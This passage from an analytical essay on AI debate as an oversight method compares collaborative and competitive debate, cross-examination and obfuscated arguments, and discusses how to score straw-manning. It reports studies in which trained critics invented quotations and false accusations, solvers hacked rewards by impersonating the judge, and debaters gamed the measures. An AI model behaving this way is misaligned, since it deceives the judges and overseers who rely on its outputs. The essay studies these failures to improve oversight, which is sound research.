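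1. Choose two to four checks that would settle the question.
2. Apply each check to both sides.
3. Find supporting quotations in the task's requirements.
4. Find the opponent's strongest correct point, then accept it or limit its scope.
5. Note any change in its own view.

In the speech itself, the debater reports the results, names one way its own argument could fail (the self-audit) and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1.

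The researchers compared this prompt with competitive debate and with debate in which the models try to agree. They scored each from 0 to 100 with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, the collaborative prompt averaged 83.5 over ten runs, agreement-seeking debate 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 81.0. The collaborative prompt therefore improved only slightly on a single model, and its large lead over competitive debate is mostly due to how badly competitive debate did.

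The collaborative version also skips the debate when the models' first answers agree, while the competitive version debates every case. Giving the competitive version the same shortcut raised its scores, but they stayed below those of the collaborative version. The collaborative transcripts also contained less fabricated evidence and fewer overconfident claims. These differences are more relevant to misrepresentation than F2 is.

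The study doesn't isolate the effect of the steelman instruction. The researchers removed the quotation check, then the confidence statement, then the self-audit, but never the steelman instruction or the collaborative aim. Removing all three parts lowered the average F2 by less than one point, to 85.6. The self-audit accounted for about 0.4 points of the drop, well within the variation between runs. On one of the three tasks, deciding whether a question is answerable, the score rose as the researchers removed parts of the prompt.

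The paper compares the stripped-down prompt's 85.6 with 57.3 for competitive debate and 75.4 for agreement-seeking debate. But in its main results for the same two models, with Llama as first debater and judge, the figures for those debates are 80.2 and 85.5, respectively. By that comparison, the stripped-down prompt does only about as well as asking the models to agree.

A tester could easily settle this by running the same debates with and without the steelman line and scoring the attributions in both. If nothing else changes, any difference in attribution accuracy or response coverage beyond chance is due to that line.

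### Restating before rebutting

A stricter rule requires B to restate the point it wants to attack, and allows the attack only after someone confirms that the restatement is faithful. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on debates between models.

In the dosing debate, B would first restate A's claim: "You claim that alerts work on every ward." A would reject this and quote its own sentence about wards with electronic records. B would then have to try again. Because A could block every rebuttal by rejecting every restatement, a neutral copy of the model should decide after the first rejection. The confirmed statement goes into the transcript above B's rebuttal, where the judge can see both.

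The rule requires extra messages, and B can evade it. B might get A to confirm an accurate statement and then argue against "every ward" anyway, so the tester has to compare the rebuttal with the confirmed statement. B also chooses which points to restate, so the rule does not prevent a weak man. A may also confirm a statement that A and B interpret differently.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was a serious problem when people debated physics puzzles in experiments that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano wrote up in 2020. The dishonest debater often used a phrase that could mean two things, then chose whichever meaning suited the point under attack. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists this work among several negative results for debates between people.

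Suppose a debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible alone, but together they count 5 twice, and the true total is four.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. The experimenter saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no record of the later turns, so it can't fit its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead. With models, the tester only has to cut the transcript off after the statement.

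Cross-examination also helps a tester decide which debater is at fault when one complains of a straw man. Suppose B cites a study of wards that keep electronic notes but prescribe on paper, and A objects that "wards with electronic records" never included those. B can ask a copy of A from the first round whether such a ward counts. If the copy answers yes, B represented A correctly and A has changed its claim. The tester should ask several copies, because copies of an honest debater could give different answers to an obscure question.

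### Flaws that nobody can locate

Cross-examination did not solve a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a false conclusion in which neither debater knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can be sure that a flaw exists but unable to point to it.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and gives as reasons that there is no prime factor below a certain value X and none above it. At least one of these reasons must be false. But if X is chosen so that the two reasons are equally likely to be false, the honest debater can't say which one is false without finding a factor. The judge might distrust an argument of this form, but the physics debates produced versions that were harder to tell from honest arguments.

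Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If one step in 100 is wrong, a judge who checks five at random will find it only 5% of the time. Response coverage can be misleading too, because a debater could correctly answer the other 99 steps and score 99% without addressing the flawed one.

A newer design, prover–estimator debate, is meant to avoid the problem by having one side assign probabilities to the other's claims. Its guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. When researchers trained language models with it in 2026, the theory's assumptions about how the players learn did not hold.

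An obfuscated argument need not misstate anything the opponent said, so it isn't a straw man. It still matters for testing because the honest reply ("there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it") looks just like an unfounded accusation. A rule that penalises every objection that doesn't quote a passage will penalise some correct ones.

### What one reply can correct

A right of reply is the simplest rule, and it works best when the evidence of distortion is in the debater's own earlier words.

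| Misrepresentation | Can the opponent expose it in one reply? |
|---|---|
| False attribution ("every ward") | Yes, by quoting what it said |
| Words cut from their context | Yes, by restoring the next sentence |
| Attack on the weakest point only | Yes, if it has room to list the unanswered points |
| Invented position | Partly; it can deny the claim, but the judge has to search the transcript |
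| Omitted evidence | Only if it has that evidence and notices the gap |
| Phrase that changes meaning | Usually not without cross-examination |
| Concealed doubt | No, because the evidence is private |
| Flaw hidden in a long argument | No, if it can't find the flaw |
| Any distortion in the final speech | No, because there is no reply |

A debater can also make more distortions than its opponent has room to correct. The correction "I said that alerts probably help on wards with electronic records" takes 11 words, so an opponent with a 100-word limit couldn't correct ten such distortions even if it made no argument of its own.

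*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most relevant experiment on replies. A solver answered mathematics problems and a critic attacked the solutions. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. During training, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer, and the solver's final accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, allowing a reply made no difference.

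The reply protected the verdict but did not improve the debaters' conduct. The critic behaved much as before, and the solver responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

Other studies found less benefit from letting debaters reply to each other. Arnesen and colleagues report that judges were just as accurate after one round as after two, although neither side could reply in the first. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

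These results don't show whether replies correct straw men. In most of these studies, the judge could examine the solution directly or compare quotations from a story, so it may not have needed the reply. A more informative experiment would plant a false attribution and vary only whether the misrepresented debater can reply. Until that is tested, a sensible precaution is to allow each debater a short correction after the final speech. The correction would not count toward the debater's word limit and could only quote the debater's own words.

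### What training rewards teach

In self-play training, copies of one model debate each other, and training makes the winning behaviour more likely. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the debater's side. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The speeches contained 96% more quoted words.

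An adviser trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of what the adviser quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Competition seems to have encouraged more useful evidence. But Arnesen and colleagues didn't measure honesty directly, and a debater assigned the wrong answer can also quote more.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares how a solver behaves when trained with and without a critic. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. With a critic, this behaviour disappeared, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with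 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The critic got worse as the solver improved. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The researchers had tried instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, or to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both prompts produced the same nitpicking. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so every honest concession lowered its reward, and training on that reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

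Training also taught a solver to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, because correct solutions won more often. But a critic told to mislead a weak judge kept inventing errors, because the judge kept believing them.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and argue against it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

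Keeping the critic fixed might avoid training it to be dishonest. Arcadia Alignment simulated training by sampling many speeches and choosing those that the judge scored best. Adding a critic often helped, but choosing higher-scoring critiques made no detectable difference. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because long training can teach a solver new ways to exploit a fixed critic, which choosing among samples can't do.

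No study covered here rewarded faithful attribution directly. The obvious method, subtracting points for each attribution that an automatic checker flags as false, could teach debaters to ignore each other, because the checker would sometimes flag faithful restatements. If each flag subtracts 0.1 points and the checker wrongly flags 10% of faithful restatements, a debater that makes ten faithful restatements would lose 0.1 points on average, while one that never mentions its opponent would lose nothing.

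### How debaters could game each measure

Rewarding response coverage as well would discourage silence, but a vague summary such as "my opponent raises points about safety, staffing and cost" could satisfy a lenient checker on both measures. To catch this, the tester can give readers the summary, A's speech and three other speeches in favour of alerts, and ask which speech the summary describes. If readers pick A's only about a quarter of the time, the summary is too vague to count.

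Debaters can also quote instead of engaging with the argument. In a sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues about why a family is travelling through space, the debater arguing that the family wants to make money quotes the grandfather's complaint that "these '23 models" were never any good. The quotation is genuine, but a complaint about a vehicle is weak evidence of the trip's purpose. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, expect debaters to acknowledge, use or critically examine each other's reasoning instead of repeating their own claims. A tester can apply this by asking a reader what reason B gave for rejecting the point it quoted, and treating the point as unanswered if the reader can't find one.

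If exposing a straw man earns points and a failed accusation loses none, debaters have a reason to allege one every time. Both debaters in the same sample open their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost identical sentences. Suppose an upheld accusation earns one point. If a failed one loses one point, accusing raises a debater's expected score only when the chance of success is above 50%. If it loses three, the chance must be above 75%. A high penalty reduces false accusations but also discourages debaters from reporting real distortions that they aren't sure they can prove.

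Measures of selective evidence are vulnerable to token counter-evidence. If B adds "three other studies found fewer errors, but they change nothing" to its four citations, the gap between its average score and the pool's shrinks from 0.92 to 0.27, even though its argument is otherwise the same. One check is to delete the added sentence and see whether the conclusion still follows from the rest of the speech as before. If it does, B mentioned the evidence without taking it into account.

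### Why one score hides faults

Combining several measures makes each harder to game alone, but someone has to choose the weights. Take two invented debaters, C and D:

| Debater | Attribution accuracy | Response coverage | Score with 80% weight on accuracy | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 30% | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80.0 | 80.0 |

C seldom misreports its opponent's case but ignores most of it, while D answers most of the case but gets one attribution in five wrong. C ranks first if accuracy has more than about 77% of the weight, and D ranks first below that. The right weight depends on what the debate is for. A judge who can't easily reread the speeches may prefer C because its descriptions are more reliable, while one who can look up every attribution may prefer D.

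Debaters with different faults can also get the same combined score. With equal weights, a debater with 100% accuracy and 60% coverage scores 80, the same as D. A developer can't tell from the combined score whether a debater needs to answer more points, as this one does, or stop distorting them, as D does.

It is therefore better to report the measures separately, with the number of attributions and main points behind each percentage. There are still strong reasons to use a single number in some settings. Training usually needs one reward for each speech, and someone choosing among 50 models needs a way to rank them. Separate measures also let a developer advertise only the one that improved.

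A tester who needs to combine the measures into one number should fix the weights before seeing any results and publish the separate measures beside it. It also helps to state how far the weights could move before the ranking changed, for example "C ranks above D only if accuracy has more than 77% of the weight," so that readers who would choose different weights can draw their own conclusions. If the number will serve as a training reward, the tester should evaluate the trained debaters with a different checker and a sample of human readings, because the debaters may have learned to exploit the checker used in training.
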